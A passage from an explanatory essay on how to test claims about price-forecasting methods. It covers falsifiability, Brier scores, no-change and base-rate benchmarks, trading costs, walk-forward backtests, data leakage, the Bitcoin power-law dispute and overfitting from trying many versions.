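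Some sellers will reasonably object that the rewritten claim doesn't capture how their method works, for instance because the method catches a few large moves but is wrong on most days. The remedy is to write a different claim, about profit over a stated period, before the test begins.

### Forecasts that cannot miss

Popper complained that astrologers word their prophecies loosely enough to fit almost any outcome, which he called "a typical soothsayer's trick". Price forecasters do this in several ways.

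A price target needs a date to be testable. Suppose a share starts at $100, typically moves $1 a day and has no drift. The chance that it touches $110 at some point is about 2.5 percent within four weeks, 53 percent within a year and 75 percent within four years. Given unlimited time, such a random walk is certain to reach $110, so the forecast "our target is $110" can never be proved wrong. A forecast with a deadline can be, but it should also specify whether the share must touch $110 before the deadline or close at or above it on the final day. Over a year, the chance of closing at or above $110 on the last day is about 26 percent, about half the chance of touching $110 at some point.

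A claim can also avoid failing by offering alternative scenarios. A chart reader might write, "As long as the share holds $95, we expect $110. A break of $95 would open the way to $85." This fits a rise or a fall, and if the share drifts sideways, the chart reader can say that it is still holding $95. Scenarios are a sensible way to plan, but they become a forecast only when the author gives each one a deadline and a probability, adds a probability for "neither", and makes the total 100 percent.

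Chart readers also attach an invalidation level to a pattern, which is a price at which they no longer consider the pattern valid. This is a sound rule for limiting losses, but it distorts the record if an author leaves out the invalidated patterns. Suppose an author publishes 100 patterns. The price reaches the target after 41 of them, hits the invalidation level after 50, and does neither by the deadline after the other nine. The author was right 82 percent of the time (41 of 50) if only the valid patterns count, but 41 percent of the time if all the forecasts count.

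Popper's last thesis concerns people who make a testable claim, see it fail, and then reinterpret it. PlanB deserves credit for putting a date on the stock-to-flow forecast. But according to *Bitcoin Price Prediction* (Baquero, 2026), a survey of research and social media posts, PlanB later shifted from specific prices to averages over the periods between halvings, and from Bitcoin's price to its "value". If every gap between the model and the market means that the market is undervaluing Bitcoin, no price can count against the model. Popper says that such a rescue is always possible, but that it destroys or at least lowers the theory's scientific status.

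### When the forecast is a probability

An honest price forecaster usually gives a probability, which complicates Popper's test because a single day's result can refute only a forecast of 100 percent. If someone says that the index has an 80 percent chance of rising tomorrow and it falls, the forecast is not refuted, because the index should fall after one in five such forecasts.

A series of forecasts can fail, though. Suppose a forecaster gives the index an 80 percent chance of rising on each of 20 separate days, and it rises on only eight of them. That is strong evidence against the forecasts, because someone whose 80 percent forecasts were accurate would do that badly in only about one of every 10,000 such series. Accurate forecasts could still produce this result by chance, so the judge has to decide before the test how unlikely a result must be to count as failure.

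The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The scorer writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts this from the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The table gives an invented example with three forecasters over five days.

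| Day | Index | Ann's chance of a rise | Ben's chance of a rise | Carla's chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | 95% | 54% | 70% |
| 2 | Up | 95% | 54% | 60% |
| 3 | Down | 95% | 54% | 40% |
| 4 | Up | 95% | 54% | 65% |
| 5 | Down | 95% | 54% | 45% |
| Brier score | | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Ann and Ben both rated "up" as more likely than not every day and were right on three days out of five, so their accuracy is the same. Ann's score is much worse because she was nearly certain on the two days when she was wrong. Her squared error on each of those days was 0.95², or 0.90, against 0.29 for Ben. Carla gave lower probabilities of a rise on the days when the index fell and scored best, though five days are far too few to show that she has any skill.

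Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of a rise is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), and lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating confidence always worsens the expected score.

Good and bad forecasters of market prices get similar scores. Suppose the index rises on 54 percent of days. A forecaster with no skill who says 54 percent every day has an expected Brier score of 0.2484, where lower is better. A skilled forecaster who can tell the days with a 58 percent chance of a rise from the equally numerous days with a 50 percent chance has an expected score of 0.2468. A judge needs to know the no-skill score to interpret the skilled forecaster's.

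### "Tomorrow equals today"

Popper required that a prediction go against what people would expect without the theory. This is also why a method must beat a benchmark, which is a simple rival forecast. "The index will be higher in ten years" is testable, but most people would expect that without any theory.

For price levels, the natural benchmark is a forecast that tomorrow's price will equal today's. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) tested this rule on the S&P 500 over about 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual closing levels, which corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.995. The typical error was 53 points, while the index climbed from about 4,500 to more than 6,000. As with the stock-to-flow line, the R-squared is high because the levels cover a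 wide range.

The same rule has an R-squared of zero on returns, because its forecast never changes and so can't account for any of the changes in returns. Its average miss of 0.8 percent is the size of the average daily move. The two calculations differ only in what the scorer compares the rule with.

Sitaula and Opitz also fitted five linear models, which used the last close together with interest rates, unemployment, consumer sentiment and several indicators popular with chart readers. All five had a correlation of 0.9971 and typical misses of 54.6 to 55.2 points, slightly worse than the rule. A study that reported only the models' results would have made them look excellent. Some studies also smooth the prices used to score forecasts, which by itself can cut the reported miss by 10 to 20 points. A study that does this and reports only the best of many training runs can publish a miss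 of 34 points when the actual miss is about 55.

This helps explain the social media posts Baquero found that claimed 95 to 99 percent accuracy for Bitcoin predictions. Such figures typically come from subtracting the average percentage error on price levels from 100. By that measure, predicting that tomorrow's price will equal today's was 99.2 percent accurate on the S&P 500. When researchers score forecasts of Bitcoin's direction on new data, accuracy is mostly in the low to mid 50s in percentage terms.

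The right benchmark depends on what the method forecasts. *Price predictability in limit order book with deep learning model* (2024) describes a deep-learning model, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers, that forecast short-term changes in share prices from the list of waiting buy and sell orders. On data from 2022 the model was right 65.9 percent of the time, well above a coin toss, but repeating the last known value was right 64.8 percent of the time. Repetition did this well because the target was a smoothed price change, and successive values of a smoothed series overlap, so each resembles the one before.

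### "Always up"

The benchmark for forecasts of direction is the base rate, meaning how often the forecast event happens anyway. If the index rose on 54 percent of the days in a test, a tool that was right 54 percent of the time did no better than someone who said "up" every day. A tool that said "up" on a random 70 percent of days and "down" on the rest would be right on about 52 percent of them (0.7 × 54 + 0.3 × 46), which is better than a coin toss but worse than always saying "up".

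When a share tends to drift upward, the base rate of rises grows with the horizon. The share in the earlier example, with a drift of 0.03 percent a day, rises on about 51 days in 100. If its returns are independent, it rises in about 55 percent of months, 68 percent of years and 93 percent of ten-year periods. A forecaster who has been right about the market's direction in seven years out of ten may simply have predicted a rise every year.

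The benchmark must follow the same rules as the method. "Always up" is fair because anyone could have adopted it before the test. Picking "always down" after a bad year would be unfair because that choice relies on knowing the outcome.

### Exchange rates against "no change"

The best-known test against the "no change" benchmark is Meese and Rogoff's *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983). Economists had several theories that explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates, inflation and trade, and these fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff fitted three such models to monthly data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast the dollar's rate against the German mark, the British pound, the yen and an average of major currencies. They forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead, then added another month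 of data, refitted the models and forecast again, repeating this until June 1981.

Meese and Rogoff also gave the models a large advantage by supplying the actual future values of the money supply and interest rates, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Even so, none of the three models had a smaller typical error than a forecast of "no change" in the main comparison, and neither did the purely statistical models.

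One variation replaced money supplies with price levels because the link between money and the economy had become unreliable. The table gives the approximate typical errors, in percent, for "no change" and for the best of the three altered models in each case.

| Dollar against | "No change", 1 month | Best model, 1 month | "No change", 12 months | Best model, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
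| Yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| Pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Average of currencies | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

The models still did not beat "no change", even though choosing the best of three after seeing the results favored them. A few other variations, such as combining two forecasts, sometimes did beat it, but no combination worked for more than one exchange rate. Although "no change" was hard to beat, its typical error for the yen was 18 percent after a year, so it was of little use to anyone planning a purchase in Tokyo.

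The models might have failed only because there was too little data to estimate their parameters. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) instead tried a wide range of parameter values from economic theory and earlier research. At short horizons, the models were still less accurate than a forecast of "no change". The gap shrank as the horizon approached twelve months, and at around two years the "no change" forecast no longer consistently had the smallest errors.

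Some economists think the "no change" benchmark is too strict for judging a theory. *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* (Engel, Mark and West) proposes other tests, such as whether exchange rates respond to economic news as the models imply. It also finds that forecasts improve when researchers pool several currencies and look further ahead. *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2024) reports that such a model now fits the dollar well, after a poor fit from the 1970s to the early 1990s. These arguments concern how well models explain exchange rates, whereas a seller of forecasts claims to know something about tomorrow's price that today's price does not already reflect. For that claim, "no change" is the right benchmark.

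### Share returns against the historical average

Because shares tend to rise, "no change" is too easy a benchmark for their returns over months or years. Researchers instead use the average of all returns up to the date of the forecast. They compare the two with the out-of-sample R-squared:

R²(out-of-sample) = 1 − Σ(*r* − *f*)² / Σ(*r* − *m*)²

Here *r* is the actual return in each period, *f* is the method's forecast and *m* is the historical average, both calculated using only earlier data. Σ sums over all periods in the test. The out-of-sample R-squared is positive if the method's squared errors add up to less than those of the historical average. If the historical average is typically off by 4.00 percentage points on a monthly return and the method by 3.98, the out-of-sample R-squared is 1 − (3.98 / 4.00)², or 1 percent. If the method is off by 4.04, it is −2 percent. The minus sign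 sometimes surprises people, because an ordinary regression's R-squared on its own data can't fall below zero.

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, applied this comparison to the measures that academics had proposed for forecasting the US equity premium, which is the share market's return minus the short-term interest rate. The measures included dividends, earnings, interest rates and inflation, and the data went back as far as 1871 and ended in 2005. Most of the measures had predicted poorly for 30 years, even in-sample. Many owed their earlier success to the years up to the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. An investor who had used them to decide when to hold shares would not have benefited.

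Critics replied that out-of-sample tests waste data and so can miss a real but weak relationship. Welch and Goyal accept that someone completely confident in a model should use all the data. But they argue that nobody has grounds for such confidence, and that forecasting later data is a natural way to test whether a relationship is stable.

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, argued that the test had been unfair to the forecasters. In the early 1930s share prices were very low compared with earnings, which in theory implies high future returns. A regression fitted to the few years of data then available estimated the opposite relationship and forecast a loss, which no sensible investor would have believed. Campbell and Thompson therefore set a measure's effect to zero whenever its estimated sign contradicted theory, and the forecast to zero whenever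 it was negative. These two rules never made the results worse and almost always improved them.

When they also took the size of the effect from a simple theory of share values instead of estimating it, the out-of-sample R-squared for monthly forecasts ranged from 0.24 to 0.97 percent, compared with −0.66 to 0.32 percent for unrestricted forecasts. One weakness is that they checked the expected sign against the full sample, which includes decades that an investor in the 1930s could not have seen.

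Campbell and Thompson show that a monthly R-squared below 1 percent can matter. The benchmark is the square of the market's Sharpe ratio, which is about 1.2 percent for monthly US share returns since 1871. One earnings measure achieved a monthly R-squared of 0.43 percent, which could raise an investor's average return above the risk-free rate by 0.43 / 1.2, or 36 percent. Part of that gain comes from taking more risk, and the calculation ignores trading costs. By the same reasoning, a monthly R-squared of 10 percent would raise the return about tenfold. They conclude that investors should be suspicious of a very high R-squared.

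The later evidence is mixed but mostly disappointing. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) tested 29 measures from 26 newer papers, along with the original 17, on data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new measures were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out-of-sample, though a few held up. In an earlier version with data to 2020, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* (Welch, Goyal and Zafirov), one measure had an R-squared of 3.79 percent in-sample and −2.21 percent out-of-sample. Another, based on the gap between companies' reported profits and their cash income, had 12.8 percent in-sample and 16.7 percent out-of-sample for yearly returns. With so many measures tested, a few would probably look good by luck, so those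 that held up need to be tested on further years of data.

### What trading costs do to a small advantage

A forecast can beat its benchmark and still lose money. Baquero describes a study of daily Bitcoin forecasts in which only two of twelve predictive indices produced significant trading profits, and only during large price swings.

Suppose a trader buys or sells short (bets on a fall) every day according to a forecast of direction, and closes the position a day later. The average move is 1 percent in either direction, and opening and closing a position costs 0.2 percent in fees and in the gap between buying and selling prices. If the forecasts are right a share *p* of the time, the average profit per trade is *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1 − 0.2 percent. The trader therefore needs 60 percent accuracy to break even. At 55 percent, which would be a remarkable result for daily returns, the trader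 loses 0.1 percent a day on average.

In general, the break-even accuracy is 50 percent plus half the ratio of the cost to the average move. At a cost of 0.02 percent, it falls to 51 percent. It also falls if the trader holds each position longer, because moves grow roughly with the square root of time while the cost stays the same. For a position held for a month, with an average move of about 4.6 percent, the break-even accuracy is about 52 percent. However, longer holding periods give fewer forecasts to judge.

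A trader who keeps a position open while the forecast stays the same pays less. If the forecast changes direction on half of the days, the average daily cost is 0.1 percent and the break-even accuracy is 55 percent. Because costs depend on how much a method trades, *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) calculates a break-even cost per trade from the method's profit and the amount it trades, counting a switch from a bet on a rise to a bet on a fall as two trades. A method that earns 0.05 percent a day before costs and averages one trade a day by this count breaks even if each trade costs 0.05 percent.

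The trader must do better than break even, because someone who holds the index pays the trading cost only once. If the index gains 0.03 percent a day, the trader who opens and closes a position every day needs 61.5 percent accuracy to match the holder. The rewritten advertisement therefore needs two more conditions. The signals must be right more often than always predicting "up" over the same 200 days, and trading on them must earn more after costs than holding the index.

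With the same price moves and costs, signals with 82 percent accuracy would earn 0.44 percent a day and roughly triple the trader's money in a year. Campbell and Thompson quote the saying "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" about forecasts that good.

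## Testing on past data the method has not seen

Once a claim has a deadline, a benchmark and a cost to cover, its maker can test it immediately on past prices that played no part in building the method. The result's reliability depends on how the maker divides the data and whether anything from the test period gets into the fitting.

### From one hold-out to a walk through the calendar

A hold-out is past data that the maker sets aside during development and uses once, for the test. For prices, the test period must come after the development period. A maker with data from 2005 to 2024 might build the method on 2005 to 2019 and test it on 2020 to 2024. If the maker picked test days at random instead, the fitting data could include the Monday and Wednesday around a test Tuesday, and the method could largely infer Tuesday's price from those two. The maker also has to choose the method's settings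 using only the earlier years, for instance by comparing candidate settings on 2017 to 2019.

A single hold-out is easy to run and explain, and an outsider needs to check only one date. But it covers only one stretch of one market, often a short one. In his survey of Bitcoin research, Baquero cites a 2018 study by McNally and colleagues, whose neural network correctly predicted the price's direction 52 percent of the time on a single hold-out. Over a year of daily forecasts, chance alone typically moves an accuracy figure like this by about 2.6 percentage points.

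A walk-forward test gets ten test years instead of five from the same data. The maker fits the method to data from 2005 to 2014 and forecasts 2015, then fits it again with 2015 included and forecasts 2016, and continues this way through 2024. This resembles what a user would have done at the time.

The maker also has to decide how much old data to keep. An expanding window keeps all of it, which gives the most precise estimates if the market has not changed. An average return estimated from 20 years of monthly data has half the margin of error of one estimated from five years. A rolling window keeps only the most recent data, such as the last five years. It suits patterns that fade or shift, but its estimates are noisier, and someone can tune its length to make the result look better.

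Even a walk-forward test usually produces one average error, which can hide that a method worked in rising markets and failed in falling ones. Baquero therefore recommends using several separate hold-outs from different kinds of market and reporting a result for each. He found no study with this design among the 23 he discusses in detail. He and Tinoco used five hold-outs between 2016 and 2026 to test forecasts of Bitcoin's price one to six months ahead. Their program started from a forecast of no change and could add a correction. In all five tests, the best correction it found in the earlier data was zero.

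### The gap between fitting and testing

Methods that forecast far ahead need a gap between the fitting data and the test data. Suppose a method forecasts the return over the next 12 months, and its hold-out starts on 1 January 2020. Without a gap, the last example in the fitting data, dated 31 December 2019, pairs that day's information with the return of 2020, so the maker has fitted the method to the same year it will forecast.

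The solution is to drop every training example whose outcome reaches into the test period, which here means all the examples from 2019. Marcos López de Prado, one of Bailey's co-authors, calls this purging. It removes a year of data and leaves a gap before the test period. Without the gap, a method often does unusually well in the first months of the test period and worse later, and its advantage shrinks when someone reruns the test with a gap.

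### How the future gets into a backtest

The missing gap is one example of leakage, in which information from the test period reaches the method before the test. Leakage is usually accidental, and other people often notice it before the person who caused it does.

Revised data often leak later information into a backtest. In August 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that employers had probably added 818,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2024 than its monthly reports had shown. A backtest that uses today's figures for that year would trade on a slowdown that the original reports did not show. The tester can check for this leak by rerunning the backtest with the figures as first published. If the profit disappears, it came from the revisions.

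Leaving out dead companies causes a similar problem. Suppose that out of 100 shares, ten go bankrupt within a year and lose everything, while the other 90 gain 8 percent. The average return is −2.8 percent, but a database that contains only companies still trading today shows 8 percent. Such a database especially overstates the returns of rules such as "buy whatever has fallen most", because every fallen share in it recovered enough to survive. Signs of the problem are a list of companies that matches today's index, a sample in which no share ever goes to zero, and a portfolio of everything in the sample that easily beats the market.

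Scaling is a less obvious leak. Machine-learning programs often convert prices to a range from 0 to 1 by dividing them by the highest price in the file. If the file includes Bitcoin's 2021 peak of about $69,000, a price of $1,000 in early 2017 becomes 0.014, and the program can tell from so small a number that the price will later be much higher. The maker should compute the scale from the fitting data alone. Replacing every price after a certain date with nonsense and running the program again checks for this leak and for smoothing that uses later prices. No forecast made before that date should change.

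Testing a method repeatedly on the hold-out data turns that data into fitting data, and only an honest log of the runs would reveal this. A method that does as well on the hold-out as on the data used to build it is a warning sign, since even a good method normally does somewhat worse on the hold-out. Knowledge of the hold-out period can also leak into a method through its developer's memory of past markets or through the text used to train a language model.

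### The case for Bitcoin's power law

The Bitcoin power law has gone through more of these tests than most price formulas. It says that the price grows in proportion to Bitcoin's age raised to a fixed power:

log(price) = *c* + 5.7 × log(age)

Bitcoin's age is counted from its first block on 3 January 2009. The price line is straight on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Each doubling of Bitcoin's age multiplies the price on the line by 2 to the power 5.7, or about 52. The line's percentage growth slows with age. It almost triples between Bitcoin's fifth and sixth birthdays and rises by 39 percent between the 17th and 18th.

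The physicist Giovanni Santostasi identified the line in 2018 and defends it in an interview on the Stephan Livera Podcast, *The Physics of Bitcoin* (2026). He says that when both scales are logarithmic, "you can see the behavior by your eye". He also says that the line has matched Bitcoin's general course since 2018, becomes more stable as data accumulate, and describes movements over years, not days or months.

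According to Baquero, Santostasi and the astrophysicist Stephen Perrenod also explain the line by arguing that the number of Bitcoin addresses grows with roughly the cube of Bitcoin's age and that the price depends on a power of the number of addresses. That power would have to be about 1.9, since 3 × 1.9 = 5.7. They also ran several tests of whether the relationship looks the same at all time scales, as a power law should, and concluded that the price swings around the line and returns to it. The journal *Nonlinear Science* published their paper in June 2026, according to *This Time CAN'T Be Different* (2026), an article on an industry website. The fit has an R-squared of 96 percent.

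Santostasi also says, wrongly, that "just random data doesn't do that". In *Deceleration without identification*, Baquero and Menezes (2026) simulated 1,000 price histories as random walks with constant drift. The histories had Bitcoin's average growth and volatility but no power law. When they fitted the same line to each history, the median R-squared was 90 percent, and 14 percent of the histories fitted better than the real one. The fitted powers centered on 6.1, close to the published value.

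The same two researchers examined the other arguments in an earlier paper, *Bitcoin's Power Law* (Baquero and Menezes, 2026). They fitted a different curve to Bitcoin's history, made of three S-shaped waves that each climb and then level off, and applied Santostasi and Perrenod's scale tests to it. The curve passed them all, although it isn't a power law. They also found that changes in the price came 13 to 61 days before changes in all five measures of network use they tried, including the number of addresses. That fits poorly with a theory in which growth in addresses drives the price, although the correlations were small.

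None of this shows that the line forecasts badly, and a formula can be useful even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

### Ten models at eleven dates

Baquero and Menezes ran a walk-forward test of the line's forecasts, using an expanding window. For 1 January of each year from 2014 to 2024, they fitted ten models to the daily prices before that date and forecast the price 1, 3, 6, 12, 18 and 24 months ahead.

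Five of the models were curves fitted to the whole history: the power-law line, a single S-shaped wave, the three waves, a polynomial of degree nine, and a spline, which joins short curves smoothly. Another predicted no change. The other four were standard forecasting tools that project recent movements forward: a random walk with drift, an automatically chosen ARIMA model, exponential smoothing, and a local linear trend.

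The table gives the average error in the base-10 logarithm of the price. An error of 0.30 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of two, and an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Power-law line | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
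| One wave | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Three waves | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spline | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Polynomial | 0.89 | 4.2 | 22 | 252 | 1,557 | 6,773 |
| Random walk with drift | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| ARIMA | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 1.06 | 1.62 | 2.37 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 1.43 | 1.88 |
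| Local linear trend | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 1.45 | 1.93 |

Forecasting no change in price was most accurate at one and three months. The line did poorly at those horizons because the price is often far from it and a month is too short for the gap to close. The line had the smallest error at 12 to 24 months, but its error after two years was still a factor of 2.2, so a forecast of $100,000 meant a range of roughly $45,000 to $223,000.

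The three-wave curve fitted the full history best of any curve, with a typical error of 0.24 against 0.30 for the line. At 24 months, though, its forecasts had more than twice the line's error and were also worse than a forecast of "no change". Baquero and Menezes call this model "among the worst" at long horizons, which is a little harsh, since it came fifth out of ten. It failed because the curve levels off after its last wave, so it missed every later rise. The polynomial also fitted the history better than the line, but two years ahead it was wrong by a factor almost 6,800 digits long.

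Baquero and Menezes refitted the line at each date using only earlier prices, but the idea of using a line on these axes dates from 2018. A forecaster in 2014 would have had to choose that shape before seeing the slowdown in growth that makes it fit. Only the six dates from 2019 onward test a formula that already existed.

### What eleven overlapping forecasts can show

The line's lead at long horizons could still be luck. Baquero and Menezes checked this with the Diebold–Mariano test, the standard way to compare two sets of forecasts. For each date, the tester subtracts one model's squared error from the other's. If the two models are equally accurate, these differences should average about zero. The test statistic is

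DM = average difference / standard error of that average

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The standard error is hard to estimate when forecast periods overlap. Suppose the 11 differences average 0.30 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. If they are independent, the standard error is 0.5 / √11 = 0.15, and DM is 1.99, just significant. But a two-year forecast made in January 2014 covers 2014 and 2015, and the next one covers 2015 and 2016, so a crash in 2015 would affect both. If neighboring differences have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 0.21 and DM falls to 1.44. A gap that large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time.

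The eleven two-year forecasts overlap, and together they cover the 12 years from January 2014 to January 2026, or six separate two-year periods. Each of Bitcoin's boom-and-bust cycles has taken roughly four years, so the test includes only about three.

Baquero and Menezes corrected the standard error for such links. "No change" was significantly better than the line at one month (p = 0.002) and three months (p = 0.011). The line did better than "no change" at 12, 18 and 24 months, but not significantly (p = 0.196, 0.093 and 0.079). They write in their summary that the line beat "every standard baseline" at 12 to 24 months at the 5 percent level. That is true of the four standard forecasting tools, but at 24 months all four did worse than "no change", so beating them is less impressive than it sounds.

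Even the corrected p-values are probably too small. The correction estimates the links from the same 11 numbers, and an estimate from so few can be poor. Molnar (2026), in *Bitcoin Runs on a Clock*, tested this type of correction on Bitcoin data and found that a worthless result came out significant 33 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

The dispute has continued over largely the same years of data. In reply to the May paper, Perrenod's *Bitcoin's Not-so-Hidden Structure* added a wave to the line that repeats each time Bitcoin's age roughly doubles. He reports better forecasts than the plain line's up to three years ahead, from 12 yearly starting dates that he calls independent. But his forecasts extend up to four years, and four-year forecasts made a year apart share three of those years. The ones that could be scored by mid-2026 cover 12 years, or three separate periods. He also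 added the wave after studying how the price had departed from the line over the whole history. His follow-up, *Forecasting Bitcoin Beyond the Power Law Using Log Periodicity and Financial Stress* (2026), adds financial conditions to the formula and accounts for almost 90 percent of the recent departures. Refitting a formula's numbers at each starting date does not remove the advantage of choosing its terms after seeing the data.

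### Bitcoin in November 2026

The last forecasts in the walk-forward test ended in January 2026, before most of that year's fall in Bitcoin's price. On 28 November, CFi.CN's *四大图表警示：比特币熊市周期或已彻底改变* (2026), a Chinese news report, put Bitcoin near $59,576, about 69 percent below the power law's value and below its "support line".

The size of the miss depends on which version of the line is used. A gap of 69 percent implies a line at about $192,000. An undated page from a chart vendor, Newhedge's *Power Law*, shows the line at about $153,000, which would make the gap 61 percent. Apart from one with a ceiling near the current price, the trends that Baquero and Menezes fitted in their November paper stood between about $104,000 and $130,000 in September, which makes the gap 43 to 54 percent.

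Even the largest gap is not extreme compared with the line's typical miss. A price 69 percent below the line is 0.51 away in base-10 logarithms, or about 1.7 times the typical miss of 0.30. If the misses followed a bell curve, the price would be at least that far below the line about one day in 22. Such a gap is somewhat rarer than that, because large misses have mostly been above the line. Still, the price would have to fall to $48,000 to be two typical misses below the line's $192,000. The line's margin is so wide that the price can be two-thirds below it without clearly contradicting the formula.

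Whether the law has failed therefore depends on what its promoters said would count as failure. Baquero reports that Santostasi and Perrenod's paper gives explicit criteria for falsifying the law. The more widely circulated failure points are "floors" below the line. Newhedge draws its floor at 42 percent of the line, about $64,000 on the same undated page, and the November price was about 7 percent below that floor. An anonymous fan blog's March 2024 list, *Lowest prices projected for Bitcoin on the 1st of January each year*, gives floors of $50,000 for 2026 and $70,000 for 2027. The 2026 floor held. For the 2027 floor to hold, the price would have to rise about 17 percent from its late-November level by New Year's Day.

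A price below the floor counts against the floor, but supporters of the line can read a price below the line as a bargain. In January 2026, the consultants Rosa and Balavadze described Bitcoin in *Bitcoin Pricing* as trading below its "fair value" under the power law. That reading assumes that the price returns to the line. In their November paper, Baquero and Menezes calculated how well any test could check that assumption using the slow movements in 15 years of prices. Even an ideal test would detect a real return to the line at most about 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a test that ignored the data. With records up to 2046, the detection rate would still be below 23 percent.

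They also published forecasts for several dates, which provide a clearer test of the law. For 25 December 2027, the power law's 90 percent range is $99,000 to $511,000. They warn that these ranges are probably too narrow, but a price of $60,000 on that day would still be a clear miss.

### Does testing on new data waste the old?

The Bitcoin case shows that a clean split can prove little when the record is short. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian made a similar general argument in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (2004). They argued that when a variable predicts returns in-sample but not out-of-sample, the usual cause is that in-sample tests use more data and so detect weak relationships more often. Researchers had often found this pattern, and many had concluded that the in-sample result was spurious.

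As a simplified example, suppose a variable truly explains 1 percent of the variation in monthly returns. The relationship would be statistically significant in about 59 percent of tests on 40 years of data, but in only about 19 percent of tests on the last ten years. Someone who relied on the last decade alone would therefore usually discard a real pattern.

Inoue and Kilian also pointed out that out-of-sample tests do not automatically protect against searching through many variables. Someone can try 50 variables and report only the one that forecast the hold-out data best, just as they can report only the one that fitted the original data best. In either case, the standard of significance should be stricter to allow for the search.

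In November, Baquero and Menezes took a similar approach, testing the whole record at once and setting a stricter threshold by simulating persistent price swings. Their test rejected constant growth, with a score of 3.41 against a threshold of 2.63, so Bitcoin's growth seems to have slowed. When they allowed for swings even more persistent than a random walk, the test no longer rejected constant growth. They also found that a curve with a ceiling of about $490,000 fits as well as the power law, so they could not identify the right formula even with all the data.

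Inoue and Kilian's remedy works only if the extent of the search is known. Researchers can record that for their own work, but the buyer of a trading tool has no way to know it. In-sample tests also show only whether a relationship held on average over the whole period, but a buyer needs to know whether someone could have used it at the time.

A clean split can also leave open why a method worked, as in a dispute about very large models. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, challenged the usual advice to keep models small. They fitted models with as many as 12,000 adjustable numbers to only 12 months of US share returns at a time, moving the window forward through decades of data. The inputs were thousands of random transformations of 15 standard predictors, such as dividends and interest rates. A penalty on large values kept the forecasts from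 becoming extreme. Out-of-sample trading results improved as the models grew, although by the ordinary reasoning about overfitting they should have been very poor.

In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025), Stefan Nagel accepted the reported numbers but disputed the explanation for them. He showed that when such a model has far more adjustable numbers than data points, its forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the window. Months with conditions similar to today's get the most weight, and these are usually the most recent months because dividends and interest rates change slowly. If the last three months, most recent first, returned 2, 1 and −1 percent and had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the forecast would be 1.1 percent, which is a bet that recent gains will continue.

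Such bets, known as momentum trading, happened to do well in the historical data. Nagel then applied the method to artificial returns that tended to reverse. It still made momentum bets, which lost money. He argues that the method did not learn the pattern from the data, because it would have made much the same bets whatever the data contained. Kelly and Malamud defended the original findings in a reply, *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025).

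Both sides were arguing about the same clean out-of-sample results, so splitting the data again would not have settled the dispute. Nagel's argument is a reason for the buyer of a complex tool to add a plain momentum rule to the benchmarks. If the rule earns as much as the tool over the same dates, the buyer has no reason to pay for the tool's 12,000 numbers.

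## Counting how many versions were tried

People who build trading methods usually try many versions before choosing one. Each version tested on the data, with its own choice of settings, asset or period, is a trial. If someone runs 200 trials and shows only the best, it may look impressive even when none of them works. Inoue and Kilian pointed out that a clean split between old and new data does not prevent this.

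Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, compare trying many versions of a trading strategy to testing a useless headache pill in many colors. Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding that the pill works. A company that tests 20 colors can expect one to pass. Each test may be sound, but the company would be wrong to judge the winning color as if it were the only one tested.

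### The best of ten worthless methods

Over one year, a worthless method has about a 16 percent chance of showing a Sharpe ratio of 1 or more. If someone tries ten unrelated worthless methods, the chance that at least one reaches 1 is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82 percent.

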